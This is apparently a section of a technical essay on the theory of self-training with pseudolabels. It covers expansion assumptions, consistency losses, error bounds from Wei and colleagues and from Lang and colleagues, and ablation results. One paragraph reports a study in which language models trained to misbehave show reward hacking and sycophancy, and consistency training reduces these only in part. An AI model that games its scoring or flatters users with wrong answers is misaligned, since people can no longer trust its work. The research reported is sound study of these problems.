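With c = 6 and e = 0.10, μ has to be below 0.025. Even with very large c, μ has to be below half of the teacher's error. This is hard to satisfy when the teacher is accurate. If e is 0.004 and c is 6, a μ of 0.001 is enough to remove the guarantee.

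### Counting the forced disagreements

Wei and colleagues use expansion to prove the lemma. They first sketch the proof for a student that is perfectly consistent and has a weak error of exactly e. Let V be the set of inputs that both the student and the teacher mislabel. They aim to show that P(V) is at most e/(c − 1).

Consider the neighbours of V that belong to the same class as the member of V they neighbour, and call this set N\*(V). Applying expansion in each class gives P(N\*(V)) ≥ c · P(V). Some of these neighbours may be teacher's mistakes themselves, but the teacher's mistakes have a total probability of only e. The neighbours with correct pseudolabels therefore satisfy

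P(N\*(V) \ M) ≥ c · P(V) − e = P(V) + [ (c − 1) · P(V) − e ].

Suppose P(V) is greater than e/(c − 1). The bracket is then positive, so the correctly labelled neighbours of V have a larger probability than V.

A perfectly consistent student mislabels every input x in N\*(V) \ M. Each such x neighbours a shared mistake x′, and the student gives both inputs the same label. That label is wrong for x′, so it is also wrong for x, because the two belong to the same class. The teacher labels x correctly, so the student and the teacher disagree on x.

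The student also disagrees with the teacher on the part of M outside V, because there the student is right and the teacher is wrong. This part has probability e − P(V). Adding the two kinds of disagreement gives

err(f, ỹ) > P(V) + (e − P(V)) = e,

which contradicts the starting point that the weak error is exactly e. So P(V) is at most e/(c − 1).

The student can also make new mistakes, on inputs that the teacher labels correctly. It disagrees with the teacher with probability e, and corrections account for e − P(V) of this, so new mistakes have probability at most P(V). The student's true error is the probability of shared mistakes, P(V), plus that of new ones. It is therefore at most 2P(V), which is where the theorem's factor of 2 comes from, and so at most 2e/(c − 1).

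If a class has 100 points, the teacher mislabels 10 of them and c = 6, then three mistakes shared by the student have a neighbourhood of at least 18 points. At most 10 of those are in M, so at least 8 have correct pseudolabels, and the student gets those 8 wrong. It also corrects the teacher's other 7 mistakes, so it disagrees with at least 15 pseudolabels, when only 10 disagreements are allowed. If the student shares two mistakes, the same count gives at least 12 − 10 = 2 new errors and 8 corrections, a total of 10, which is allowed. The bound is therefore two shared mistakes and two new ones, or 4 per cent.

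This count can be tightened for a perfectly consistent student. It subtracts all of M from the neighbourhood of V, to allow for neighbours that the teacher gets wrong and the student corrects. But a perfectly consistent student mislabels every member of N\*(V), so any teacher's mistake in N\*(V) is a shared mistake and already belongs to V. The inputs that the neighbourhood adds to V are therefore all ones the teacher labelled correctly, as in the first 100-point example, and the weak error is at least e + (c − 2) · P(V). If c is above 2 and the weak error is no higher than e, the student makes neither shared mistakes nor new ones, so it is perfectly accurate whatever the teacher's error was. The looser bound in Wei and colleagues' version lets the same argument cover students that are inconsistent at some inputs, as every trained network is.

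### Expansion around the teacher's mistakes only

The first 100-point class does not satisfy the theorem's assumption. Forty of its points have no neighbours, so a set of those points doesn't grow. This did no harm because the teacher labelled them correctly, and the proof uses only the neighbours of subsets of M.

Wei and colleagues therefore prove a more general result from a weaker condition, which they call additive expansion. The data satisfy (q, s)-additive expansion on M if every subset V of M with P(V) > q has

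P(N\*(V) \ M) > P(V) + s.

In words, any group of mistakes that is not too small has correctly labelled neighbours with more probability than the group, by a margin of s. The number q is the size below which a group may fail to expand. The slack s determines how far a student may depart from the pseudolabels and still be covered. The condition on the student is

P( f(x) ≠ ỹ(x), or f is not consistent at x ) ≤ e + s.

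Their Theorem A.2 then gives

err(f, y) ≤ 2(q + R(f)) + err(f, ỹ) − e.

In the 100-point class, k mistakes have 5k correctly labelled neighbours. The condition holds with q = 0 and s = 0.03, since 5k is greater than k + 3 for every k from 1 to 10. The theorem then applies to any perfectly consistent student with at most 13 disagreements. A student with exactly 13 has a true error of at most 13 − 10 = 3 points. The bound cannot be improved here, because a student that corrects all ten mistakes and mislabels three of the isolated points has exactly this error. A perfectly consistent student that copies even one mistake has at least 14 disagreements, so the theorem does not apply to it.

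The proof repeats the earlier count with one change to handle inconsistency. Let V be the set of shared mistakes at which the student is consistent, and count every input at which the student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent. If P(V) exceeded q, then N\*(V) \ M would have probability above P(V) + s. Every input in that set counts, because the student either is inconsistent there or gives the same wrong label as at a neighbour in V. The inputs in M outside V also count, because the student either is inconsistent there or is right where the teacher is wrong. The counted inputs would then have total probability above e + s, which contradicts the condition on the student.

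So P(V) is at most q, and including the inconsistent inputs, the shared mistakes have probability at most q + R(f). Corrections make up the rest of the weak error, so their probability is at least e − q − R(f). That leaves a probability of at most err(f, ỹ) − e + q + R(f) for new mistakes. Adding the upper bounds on shared and new mistakes gives the bound in the theorem.

This version also explains the weights in the objective, which look arbitrary at first. Ordinary expansion implies additive expansion for a whole range of values. Working within one class and writing e for the teacher's error there, one can choose any β between 0 and c − 1 and set

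q = β · e/(c − 1),  s = (β − 1) · e.

A larger β gives more slack but allows larger groups of mistakes to go uncorrected. Wei and colleagues choose the β that gives a particular student just enough slack, which is β = (err(f, ỹ) + R(f))/e. Substituting the resulting q into Theorem A.2 turns its right-hand side into

(c + 1)/(c − 1) · err(f, ỹ) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(f) − e,

which is L(f) for that class. If the student disagrees with the teacher so often, or is so inconsistent, that this β would be above c − 1, the lemma follows without expansion. A student's true error is never more than its weak error plus the teacher's error, and in that case L(f) is at least as large as this sum.

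The additive condition is easier to satisfy than the original one. Isolated inputs are harmless if the teacher labels them correctly, and a small group of isolated mistakes only raises q. If the teacher mislabelled the fan-forum reviews from the earlier example, q would have to be at least their share of all reviews, and the bound would count that share twice. However, M is unknown, so one cannot list its subsets without correct labels.

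### Why the teacher's worst class limits c

The proof needs the full expansion factor, but the expansion condition caps the neighbourhood's probability at 1, the total probability of the class. The largest V that can occur in the proof is the set of all the teacher's mistakes in its worst class, which has probability ā. Defining c = min{c̄, 1/ā} ensures that c · ā is at most 1, so the cap never applies.

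Suppose the teacher mislabels a quarter of a class and the data have (0.25, 10)-expansion. The neighbourhood of the mistakes can contain at most the whole class, which is four times the probability of the mistakes, so we can use only c = 4 in the proof, not c = 10. Better augmentation would not raise this limit, because it depends only on the teacher.

The same limit explains why ā must be below 1/3. The proof requires the correctly labelled neighbours of the mistakes in a class to have more than twice the probability of the mistakes. If the teacher mislabels a third of the class, all the correctly labelled inputs in it together have only twice the probability of the mistakes.

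One class with a high teacher error can weaken the result for all classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and their expansion is large enough that c depends only on the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.05 on nine classes and 0.30 on the tenth, its overall error is 0.075 and c is 3.3. Ignoring μ, the bound is about 0.064, only slightly below the teacher's error. If the same overall error were spread evenly, c would be 13.3 and the bound about 0.012. It may therefore be worth spending a limited budget for correct labels on the teacher's worst class, even if that class contributes little to the overall error.

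### Reducing the dependence on the teacher's error

The bound in Theorem 4.3 includes a multiple of the teacher's error, however well separated the classes are. One way to shrink that term is to repeat the procedure, using the student as the next teacher. With c = 6 and μ = 0.001, an initial teacher error of 0.10 gives a bound of 0.042 after one round, 0.019 after two and 0.010 after three. With more rounds, the bound approaches 2c/(c − 3) · μ, which is 0.004 here.

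But each new teacher has to satisfy the assumption in every class. With two equally common classes, an overall error of 0.042 means an error of at most 0.085 in either, which is low enough for the student to become the next teacher. With twenty equally common classes, the overall bound alone would allow an error of 0.85 in one class.

The other way is to treat consistency as a constraint, as Wei and colleagues do in their analysis of learning without pseudolabels. Their student minimises its consistency loss and must assign a sufficient share of the inputs to every class. Its error is then at most max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ, up to a renaming of the classes, and this bound has no term for a teacher. Wei and colleagues remark that a similar guarantee would hold with pseudolabels if the student's consistency loss were small and expansion held for all sets with up to half of a class.

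Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, worked out such a guarantee. Their student has the lowest weak error among all classifiers whose consistency loss is at most μ. They mainly had in mind a student that moves to a new population, but the result also covers the case where the teacher and the student face the same one. The bound is then

err(f, y) ≤ max{ (c + 1)/(c − 1), 3 } · 4μ/γ,

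for any c above 1, provided that sets with up to half of the relevant group expand. The number γ is the teacher's margin, meaning the gap between the share of inputs that get the correct pseudolabel and the share that get the most common wrong one. With two classes and a teacher error of 0.10 throughout, γ is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

At c = 1.5 and μ = 0.001, the bound is 5 × 0.004/0.8 = 0.025. Theorem 4.3 does not apply when c is this small. Even a teacher with an error of 0.40 has a margin of 0.20, which gives a bound of 0.10 on its student's error. The teacher's accuracy still affects the bound through γ, but for any positive margin the bound goes to zero as μ does.

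Expansion and a small consistency loss already force the student to give nearly all of a connected group the same label. In the example with c = 1.5, the inputs that the student labels differently from the majority of their group have a total probability of at most 0.005. This argument therefore needs the pseudolabels only to choose one label for each group, and minimising weak error tends to choose the label that the teacher gives most often. Within each group, the teacher only has to give the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

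Cai and colleagues also require expansion only within groups, which may be smaller than classes. The dog class could consist of several unconnected breeds, as long as each breed expands and the teacher has a positive margin on each. A teacher that labels most dogs correctly but calls most poodles sheep would not meet this condition. A consistent student could then lower its weak error by calling every poodle a sheep.

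## Training for consistency with finite data

The bounds on the student's error are only useful if training makes the consistency loss small. Wei and colleagues define this loss as

R(f) = P( some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ f(x) ).

An input counts fully towards R(f) if even one of its transformations changes the student's label, and otherwise not at all. Suppose an image has 1,000 transformations, and a student labels the image and 999 of them "dog" but the other one "cat". That image adds as much to R(f) as one whose label changes under half of its transformations. If every image had one such exception, R(f) would be 1, even though a randomly chosen transformation would keep its image's label 99.9 per cent of the time.

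The proofs require this strictness because the transformation sets of two neighbours may share only one point, and that might be the one point where the student is inconsistent. A student that is consistent only on average can still be accurate, but proving this requires a stronger form of expansion.

### What consistency achieves without labels

R(f) doesn't involve any labels except the student's own, so one can try to minimise it on unlabelled data alone. The obvious problem is that a student that calls everything a dog has a consistency loss of zero. Wei and colleagues therefore require every class to receive a minimum share of the inputs. Their objective is to

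minimise R(f) subject to P( f(x) = i ) > max{ 2/(c − 1), 2 } · R(f) for every class i.

The constant student has R(f) = 0, so the constraint requires every class to have a share above zero, but every class except the one it predicts has a share of zero.

The constraint also excludes a student that is almost constant. Suppose c = 1.5, so every share must be above 4R(f), and the student uses the label "cat" only for a small patch of dogs. Let u be the probability of the part of the patch where the student is consistent. By expansion, the neighbours outside this part that are also dogs have a total probability of at least 0.5u. The student must be inconsistent at all of them, because a consistent neighbour would also be labelled "cat" and so already be in the part. R(f) is therefore at least 0.5u, and u is at most 2R(f). The inconsistent inputs in the patch add at most R(f), so the whole patch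 has a share of at most 3R(f), which is too small to satisfy the constraint.

The same reasoning proves that every label has to be the majority label of some true class, counting only consistent inputs. No class can have two majority labels, and there are as many labels as classes, so labels and classes match one to one. What remains is to bound the inputs that have a minority label in their class. For c below 2, the consistent ones have a total probability of at most R(f)/(c − 1), by the argument used for u. For larger c, they have at most R(f). Adding the inconsistent inputs gives an error of at most

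max{ c/(c − 1), 2 } · R(f)

for every student that satisfies the constraint. The correct labelling satisfies it if the smallest class has a probability above max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ, and its consistency loss is at most μ. The best student f̂ has a consistency loss no higher than that, which gives Theorem 3.6:

error of f̂, under the best renaming of the classes ≤ max{ c/(c − 1), 2 } · μ.

The renaming is necessary because unlabelled data can show that dogs form a group, but not that the group is called "dog". A few correctly labelled examples would usually be enough to determine the names. With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.001, the bound is 0.003. Raising c above 2 doesn't improve the bound, because a set containing half of a class cannot more than double in size.

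Expansion has to hold for sets containing up to half of a class, since a student might split a class in half. Suppose there are three equally common classes (dogs, cats and boats), and the dogs form two unconnected halves. A student could give each half of the dogs its own label and use the third label for both cats and boats. Its consistency loss could be zero and every label would cover a large share of the inputs, but the student would be wrong on half of all inputs even with the best matching of labels to classes.

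Any c above 1 is enough here, while the theorem for pseudolabels needs c above 3. A student can lower its weak error by fitting wrong pseudolabels, so expansion has to make the total loss higher for fitting them than for correcting them. Without pseudolabels, there is no such gain to outweigh. The constraint also excludes students with a large consistency loss, whereas the lemma for pseudolabels has to cover them.

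### Three training methods

Gradient descent cannot minimise R(f) directly, because the loss stays flat as the predicted probabilities change and then jumps when the predicted label flips. B(x) also contains too many points to check them all. Practical methods use predicted probabilities instead of labels, and examine one or a few transformations at a time.

Virtual adversarial training (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to the theoretical loss. For each input, it searches for the small change that shifts the model's predicted probabilities most. Training then reduces that shift, averaged over labelled and unlabelled inputs. An exact search would be too slow, so Miyato and colleagues approximate this change with a few extra passes through the network.

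The approximate search can miss a change that would flip the label. The training loss also measures how far the probabilities move, not whether the label flips. Suppose there are two classes and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The label flips, so the input counts in full towards R(f), but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is only 0.0008. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same but the divergence is 0.46. The training loss can therefore be low even when many labels flip at inputs where the student is unsure.

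Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replace the search with random sampling. They sample an augmented version of each unlabelled input and train the model to give it the same prediction it currently gives the original. They augment images with random distortions, and paraphrase text by translating it from English into French and back. They skip inputs on which the model isn't confident. On a standard set of film reviews, a model using 20 labelled examples had an error of 4.2 per cent, lower than the best earlier model, which used 25,000.

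Xie and colleagues explain their method with a graph that links inputs to their augmented versions. If augmentation never changes the correct label, one labelled example is enough to label everything connected to it. This condition resembles expansion but doesn't account for how many inputs link the parts of a class. If only a few rare images link two halves of a class, the graph is still connected, but a student can give the halves different labels and be inconsistent only on those images. The expansion factor measures how much inconsistency such a split requires.

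FixMatch, by Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), combines consistency with pseudolabels. The model predicts the class of a weakly augmented image, such as one that is flipped or slightly shifted. If it gives a class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudolabel, and the model trains to predict it from a heavily distorted version of the same image. The current student is therefore also the teacher, and the pseudolabels change during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Sohn and colleagues reported that with 250 labelled images, pseudolabelling alone had an error of 49.8 per cent, unsupervised data augmentation 8.8 per cent and FixMatch 5.1 per cent.

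| Loss | Transformations examined | What it compares | Unlabelled inputs that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(f) | All of B(x) | Labels | All |
| Virtual adversarial training | Approximately the worst small change | Probabilities | All |
| Unsupervised data augmentation | A random augmentation | Probabilities | Those with a confident prediction |
| FixMatch | A random strong augmentation | Probabilities with a pseudolabel | Those with a confident prediction |

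The last two methods probably skip the inputs whose labels flip most easily, so a low loss on the remaining inputs doesn't show that R(f) is small.

### Prompts as transformations

More recent work applies consistency training to language models, using different wordings of a prompt as the transformations. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes methods that penalise differences between a model's output distributions across wordings of the same example. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) presents a method that aligns a model's internal representations of these variants without labels, and tests it on prompt formats not used in training. Other methods pair a clean prompt with a "wrapped" one that adds a misleading cue, such as the user's wrong guess at the answer, and train the model to respond to both in the same way. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends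 this from outputs and activations to attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text influences the others.

Consistency training can also reinforce errors. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 language models that they had trained to misbehave. Two methods reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 80 per cent of runs. Sycophancy, which in these tests meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method. They suggest that consistency training suppresses misbehaviour that varies with the prompt and may amplify stable misbehaviour.

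That would fit the theory, in which consistency corrects an error only if the transformations link it to enough correct answers. However, fine-tuning the models on their own outputs, without selecting for consistency, accounted for much of the reduction in the experiments, so the results are only weak evidence for this explanation.

### From training inputs to the population

A student that is consistent on every training input might still be inconsistent on other inputs. Wei and colleagues rule this out for networks that are consistent on the training set with a margin of safety.

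The ordinary margin of a prediction is the gap between the score of the chosen label and that of the runner-up. It works well for linear classifiers, but in a deep network each layer can magnify small differences from the layer before. The gap at the output is therefore not very informative by itself, and some bounds based on it grow exponentially with depth. Wei and Ma (2019) proposed an alternative, the all-layer margin, in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*. It is the size of the smallest combined disturbance to the outputs of all the layers that makes the network's label wrong, where each layer's disturbance is scaled to the size of that layer's input.

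For consistency, let m(x) be the smallest all-layer margin at any point of B(x), taking the student's own label for x as the right one. If the student gives some point of B(x) a different label, m(x) is zero. Theorem 3.7 states that, with high probability over the draw of n unlabelled training inputs, every feedforward network satisfies

R(f) ≤ (share of training inputs with m(x) ≤ t) + Õ( √w · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖ / (t√n) ) + ζ

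for every threshold t above 0. Here w is the width of the widest hidden layer, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i, and ζ is a smaller term that also shrinks as n grows. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The first term counts the training inputs where the student is inconsistent or is consistent by too small a margin. The second term accounts for the difference between the training set and the population. Ignoring the hidden factors, if √w · Σ‖Wᵢ‖ is 10 and t is 1, the second term is 0.1 with 10,000 inputs and 0.01 with a million. Doubling t halves the second term but may increase the first.

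Wei and colleagues prove a matching bound for the weak error, whose first term is the share of training inputs with a small margin for the pseudolabel. Substituting both bounds into Lemma 4.2 gives a bound on the student's true error that uses only quantities from the training set and the teacher's error e.

To bring the second term down to a chosen size ε, n has to grow in proportion to

( √w · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖ / (tε) )².

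In this sense, the sample size is polynomial in the margin. A further result links the margin to Lipschitzness, which is how fast a function's output can change with its input. For networks with smooth activation functions, the all-layer margin has a lower bound that falls as the layers become more sensitive around the training inputs. A network with less sensitive layers can therefore be trained on fewer inputs.

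Nearest-neighbour methods need training data close to every new input. Dividing each side of a 20-dimensional cube into ten parts gives 10²⁰ cells, so a method that needs an example in each cell needs at least 10²⁰ examples. The bound for networks does not explicitly depend on dimension, but it requires a network that can separate the classes by a large margin. If the best achievable margin shrank exponentially as the dimension grew, the required sample would grow exponentially too.

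The margin m(x) is also hard to compute, because it requires finding both the worst transformation and the smallest disturbance. An approximate search can miss them and overestimate the margin, which makes the estimate of the first term too small. With such estimates, the theorem can indicate the student's consistency but not certify it.

### An ablation on six pairs of datasets

Wei and colleagues tested the parts of their objective by adding them one at a time. In each of six experiments, they trained a teacher on a labelled source dataset and a student on the teacher's pseudolabels for a different target dataset. Four of the datasets contain digits, which are handwritten in MNIST, recoloured in MNIST-M, photographed on houses in SVHN and computer-generated in SynDigits. SynSigns contains synthetic traffic signs and GTSRB contains real ones, while STL-10 and CIFAR-10 contain photographs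 of animals and vehicles.

Wei and colleagues first trained the students on pseudolabels alone. They then added virtual adversarial training, followed by an algorithm from Wei and Ma that enlarges the all-layer margin. Finally, they dropped some of the pseudolabels that the student fitted worst and trained it to make confident predictions of its own on those inputs. The table gives the percentage of target images that each model labelled correctly.

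| Training | MNIST to SVHN | MNIST to MNIST-M | SVHN to MNIST | SynDigits to SVHN | SynSigns to GTSRB | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 35.8 | 57.3 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 77.8 | 58.7 |
| Pseudolabels | 38.3 | 60.7 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 62.0 |
| + virtual adversarial training | 41.7 | 79.8 | 97.6 | 93.4 | 90.5 | 62.3 |
| + all-layer margin | 42.5 | 81.4 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 63.9 |
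| + ignoring some pseudolabels | 46.8 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 67.0 |
| Last version without pseudolabels | 20.6 | 28.9 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 42.8 | 67.6 |

Each addition raised accuracy on every pair. Virtual adversarial training added 19 percentage points on MNIST-M but only 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The all-layer margin added between 0.3 and 2.5 points. Except for the row for ignoring some pseudolabels, which averages three runs, the figures come from single runs, so the smallest gains could be noise. Wei and colleagues also used labelled target images to tune the training settings and choose when to stop, which someone without target labels couldn't do.

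Ignoring some pseudolabels helped a good deal, and the theory may explain why. If training keeps pulling a student back towards the wrong pseudolabels, its predictions become uncertain, so its predicted labels change easily.

The last row shows results for students that learned from the labelled source data and trained for consistency and confidence on the target, without pseudolabels. They did worse than the teacher on five of the six pairs. One possible reason is that their objective had no constraint like the one in Theorem 3.6, which requires every class to have a minimum share of the target inputs.

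On three of the pairs, the teacher mislabelled more than 40 per cent of the target images. Its error on the worst class was therefore above the one-third limit in Theorem 4.3, yet the students still improved on the teacher. The experiments support the choice of training objective, but the theorem cannot explain the gains on those three pairs.

### Whether training reaches a low value

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?*, object that Wei and colleagues analyse a single round of training, whereas practitioners usually repeat it. They also object that the analysis concerns the global optimum of a non-convex problem, with no account of how training could find it. (They credit Wei and colleagues only with a result for infinitely many unlabelled inputs, which overlooks Theorem 3.7.)

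The objection about the optimum applies to Theorem 4.3, which describes the best student, but Lemma 4.2 bounds every student's error by the value of its objective, even if training didn't find the optimum. The lemma also applies to the last of several rounds if that round's teacher satisfies the assumption and labels every input. In the standard procedure that Amini and colleagues describe, each round adds pseudolabels for only some of the remaining inputs, so the lemma doesn't directly cover the early rounds.

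The lemma doesn't show that gradient descent will reach a low value. A network might end up copying its teacher, with a weak error near zero and a large consistency loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated training converges, but for a much simpler problem. Their network has one hidden layer and predicts numbers instead of classes. The inputs are Gaussian, and an unknown network of the same shape generates the correct outputs. Training must also start with weights close to those of the unknown network and use at least a quarter of the labelled examples that ordinary supervised learning would need.

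Under these conditions, each round brings the weights closer to a point between their starting values and the correct ones. The remaining distance from that point shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of unlabelled inputs, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves it. The simple architecture makes it possible to prove this by tracking the weights through training.

Neither analysis predicts which solution training will reach for a deep network on real data. After training, one can estimate the objective and apply the lemma if the value is low. A high value could mean that the classes are poorly separated, that the network cannot represent a good solution, or that training failed to find one, and the lemma gives no way to tell these apart.

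## Bounding the student's error on inputs the teacher labels

Wei and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 assumes that every input has a pseudolabel and gives a single bound for the whole population. When the teacher can abstain, pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion can occur separately, so Lang and colleagues give covered inputs a bound of their own. It holds no matter how few inputs the teacher covers.

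The bound applies to one class at a time. Sᵢ, the covered inputs of class i, consists of the set G that the teacher labels correctly and the set M that it mislabels. The teacher's error α, still assumed to be below one half, is P(M | Sᵢ). As a running example, suppose 1,000 negative reviews contain one of the two words in the film-review rule. If the rule labels 800 of them negative and 200 positive, then G has 800 reviews, M has 200, and α is 0.2.

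### Relative expansion

Wei and colleagues compare the probability of a set with that of its neighbourhood in the same class. Lang and colleagues instead compare shares of two separate regions, A and B. Their Definition 3 says that the data satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every subset U of B with P(U | B) > q has

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

For pseudolabel correction, B is G and A is M. Suppose that a set of 400 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews has 160 neighbours among the mislabelled ones. The set is 50 per cent of G and its neighbours are 80 per cent of M, a ratio of 1.6. If G as a whole has 180 neighbours in M, or 90 per cent of M, its ratio is only 0.9. The relative expansion factor is the lowest ratio over all sets that have to expand, so here it is at most 0.9.

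The factor cannot exceed 1 if B has to expand, because B has a share of 1 and cannot reach more than the whole of A. The set reached can contain fewer examples than the set that expands. With a factor of 0.8, for example, the 800 reviews in G only have to reach about 160 of the 200 in M. The remaining fifth of the teacher's mistakes may have no correctly labelled neighbours, as with the forum reviews that resembled only each other.

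The number q is the minimum size at which a set must expand, whereas a in the (a, c) condition was the maximum.

The direction of the expansion also changes. The earlier proof started from a mislabelled input on which the student copies the teacher's mistake, and showed that a consistent student must also be wrong on that input's correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues start from a correctly labelled input that the student gets right, and show that a consistent student must also be right on its mislabelled neighbours. Both proofs use the same links between inputs, since the neighbour relation is symmetric, but they need different sets to have enough neighbours.

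### Only sets that a student could produce

Definition 3 covers every large subset of G, including many that have nothing to do with any student. The proof uses only one set per student, namely the inputs in G at which the student is both correct and consistent. Definition 4 therefore requires expansion only for a chosen collection of sets. If F is the model class, meaning all the classifiers that training can choose from, the collection consists of the sets

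{ x in G : f(x) = y(x) and f is consistent at x }, for each f in F.

Suppose the student is a linear classifier on embeddings, and neighbours are inputs with nearby embeddings. Each of these sets is then roughly the part of G on the correct side of a flat boundary, minus a strip next to the boundary. A random set of reviews from G would not normally have this form, so it doesn't matter whether it expands.

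The restriction weakens the assumption, but it also makes the expansion factor depend on the teacher, which determines G and M, and on the student's model class. The expansion factor of Wei and colleagues depends only on the data and the neighbourhood.

### Counting the corrections

Suppose a perfectly consistent student disagrees with the rule on 220 of the 1,000 reviews, a weak error of 0.22. Let k be the number of the rule's 200 mistakes that it corrects. These corrections account for k of the disagreements. The other 220 − k are new mistakes, on reviews that the rule labelled correctly. The student is therefore right on

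800 − (220 − k) = 580 + k

of the reviews in G. Any neighbour of these reviews in M belongs to the same class, and the student gives it the same label, so the student is right about the neighbour too. With a relative expansion factor of 0.8, such neighbours make up at least 0.8 × (580 + k)/800 of M. All of them are corrections, so

k/200 ≥ 0.8 · (580 + k)/800,

which gives k ≥ 145. The student's true errors are the 200 − k mistakes that it copies and the 220 − k new ones, a total of 420 − 2k. This is at most 130, so its true error is at most 0.13, well below the rule's 0.20.

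With an expansion factor of 0.4, the same steps guarantee only about 64 corrections and allow up to 291 errors. The bound is then 0.29, which doesn't show any improvement on the teacher. The weak error is 0.22 in both cases, so the difference between the bounds comes entirely from the expansion factor.

Now suppose the factor is 0.8 but the student is inconsistent at 50 of the reviews. In the worst case, all 50 are reviews in G that the student labels correctly, and their neighbours no longer have to receive the same label. Only 530 + k reviews still force corrections. The guaranteed number of corrections falls to 132.5, and the bound rises from 0.13 to 0.155.

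### Theorem B.1

The general result has the same structure. Let Rᵢ(f) be the share of Sᵢ at which the student is not consistent. Suppose that the sets described above satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (M, G), and that the student satisfies

P( f(x) ≠ ỹ(x), or f is not consistent at x | Sᵢ ) ≤ 1 − q − α.

Theorem B.1 then states that

err(f, y | Sᵢ) ≤ [ err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′α · Rᵢ(f) ] / (1 − 2c′α),

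where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

The condition on the student ensures that the set used in the proof is large enough for the expansion assumption to apply. Wherever the student is wrong in G, it disagrees with the teacher. If disagreements and inconsistencies together have probability at most 1 − q − α, the student is correct and consistent on at least a share q/(1 − α) of G, and so on at least q. (The proof by Lang and colleagues multiplies by 1 − α at this step where it should divide, but the theorem still holds.) In the example with a perfectly consistent student, q can be as high as 0.58, so sets containing up to 58 per cent of the correctly labelled reviews need not expand.

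The constant c′ restates the factor in terms of the student's overall accuracy. Write t for the true error of a perfectly consistent student on Sᵢ. Expansion implies that the student corrects at least a share c′(1 − t) of the teacher's mistakes. Each correction appears in the weak error but not in the true error, and it removes one of the teacher's errors, so

t ≤ err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) + α − 2α · (share of M corrected) ≤ err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) + α − 2c′α(1 − t).

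Solving for t gives the theorem with Rᵢ(f) = 0. With two classes, the first inequality is an equality. With more classes, the student can also replace one wrong label with another, which adds to its weak error without correcting anything, but the bound still holds.

The formula contains no separation term μ, because the expansion condition counts only neighbours of the same class. Poor separation affects the bound through Rᵢ(f), because a student that correctly labels two neighbours from different classes is inconsistent at both.

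Each class has its own α and c. If the bounds for negative and positive reviews are 0.13 and 0.29, and the two classes are equally common among covered reviews, the bound for all covered reviews is 0.21. The theorem still proves correction for the negative reviews. In Theorem 4.3, by contrast, the teacher's worst class limits c for every class. The partition can also be finer than the classes, for instance by film genre, as long as all inputs in each part have the same correct label. That helps when some parts of a class expand much more than others.

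### The simplified bound

Theorem 4.1 is easier to read but looser. It requires q < ¾(1 − 2α), and the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Under these conditions,

err(f, y | Sᵢ) ≤ err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · Rᵢ(f).

Without expansion, the true error is at most the weak error plus α, which is 0.42 in the example. The theorem lowers this bound by 3cα/2. If the student is perfectly consistent, the condition guarantees that it predicts correctly on at least three quarters of G, and therefore corrects at least a fraction 3c/4 of M. Each corrected input is included twice in the sum, once in the weak error and once in α, although the student labels it correctly, so the bound falls by twice 3cα/4.

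The table compares the two theorems for α = 0.2 and a weak error of 0.22. The second and last columns are for a perfectly consistent student.

| Relative expansion factor | Teacher's mistakes corrected, at least | Theorem B.1, fully consistent | Theorem B.1, 5 per cent inconsistent | Theorem 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97 per cent | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 73 per cent | 0.13 | 0.155 | 0.18 |
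| 0.6 | 51 per cent | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 32 per cent | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 15 per cent | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Theorem B.1 holds for any positive c, but here it proves correction only if c is above about 0.64. Theorem 4.1 is looser and can fail to prove a correction that Theorem B.1 proves. With c = 0.8 and 5 per cent inconsistency, Theorem 4.1 bounds the student's error at 0.213, which is above the teacher's error, while Theorem B.1 bounds it at 0.155. Lang and colleagues use Theorem B.1 for the bounds they calculate from data.

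For a perfectly consistent student, Theorem 4.1 guarantees correction whenever the weak error is below 3cα/2, which is 0.24 when c = 0.8 and α = 0.2. The student should therefore fit the pseudolabels reasonably well, although Theorem B.1 also implies a limit on how well a consistent student can fit them.

### Students that can copy the teacher

If the model class contains an exact copy of the teacher, the expansion condition generally fails. The published version of the paper by Lang and colleagues adds this result as Proposition 4.1. A copy of the rule is right on all 800 reviews in G and wrong on all 200 in M. Any review in G with a neighbour in M gets a different label from that neighbour, so the copy is inconsistent there. Within G, the copy can be consistent only at reviews with no neighbours in M, so the relative expansion factor is zero.

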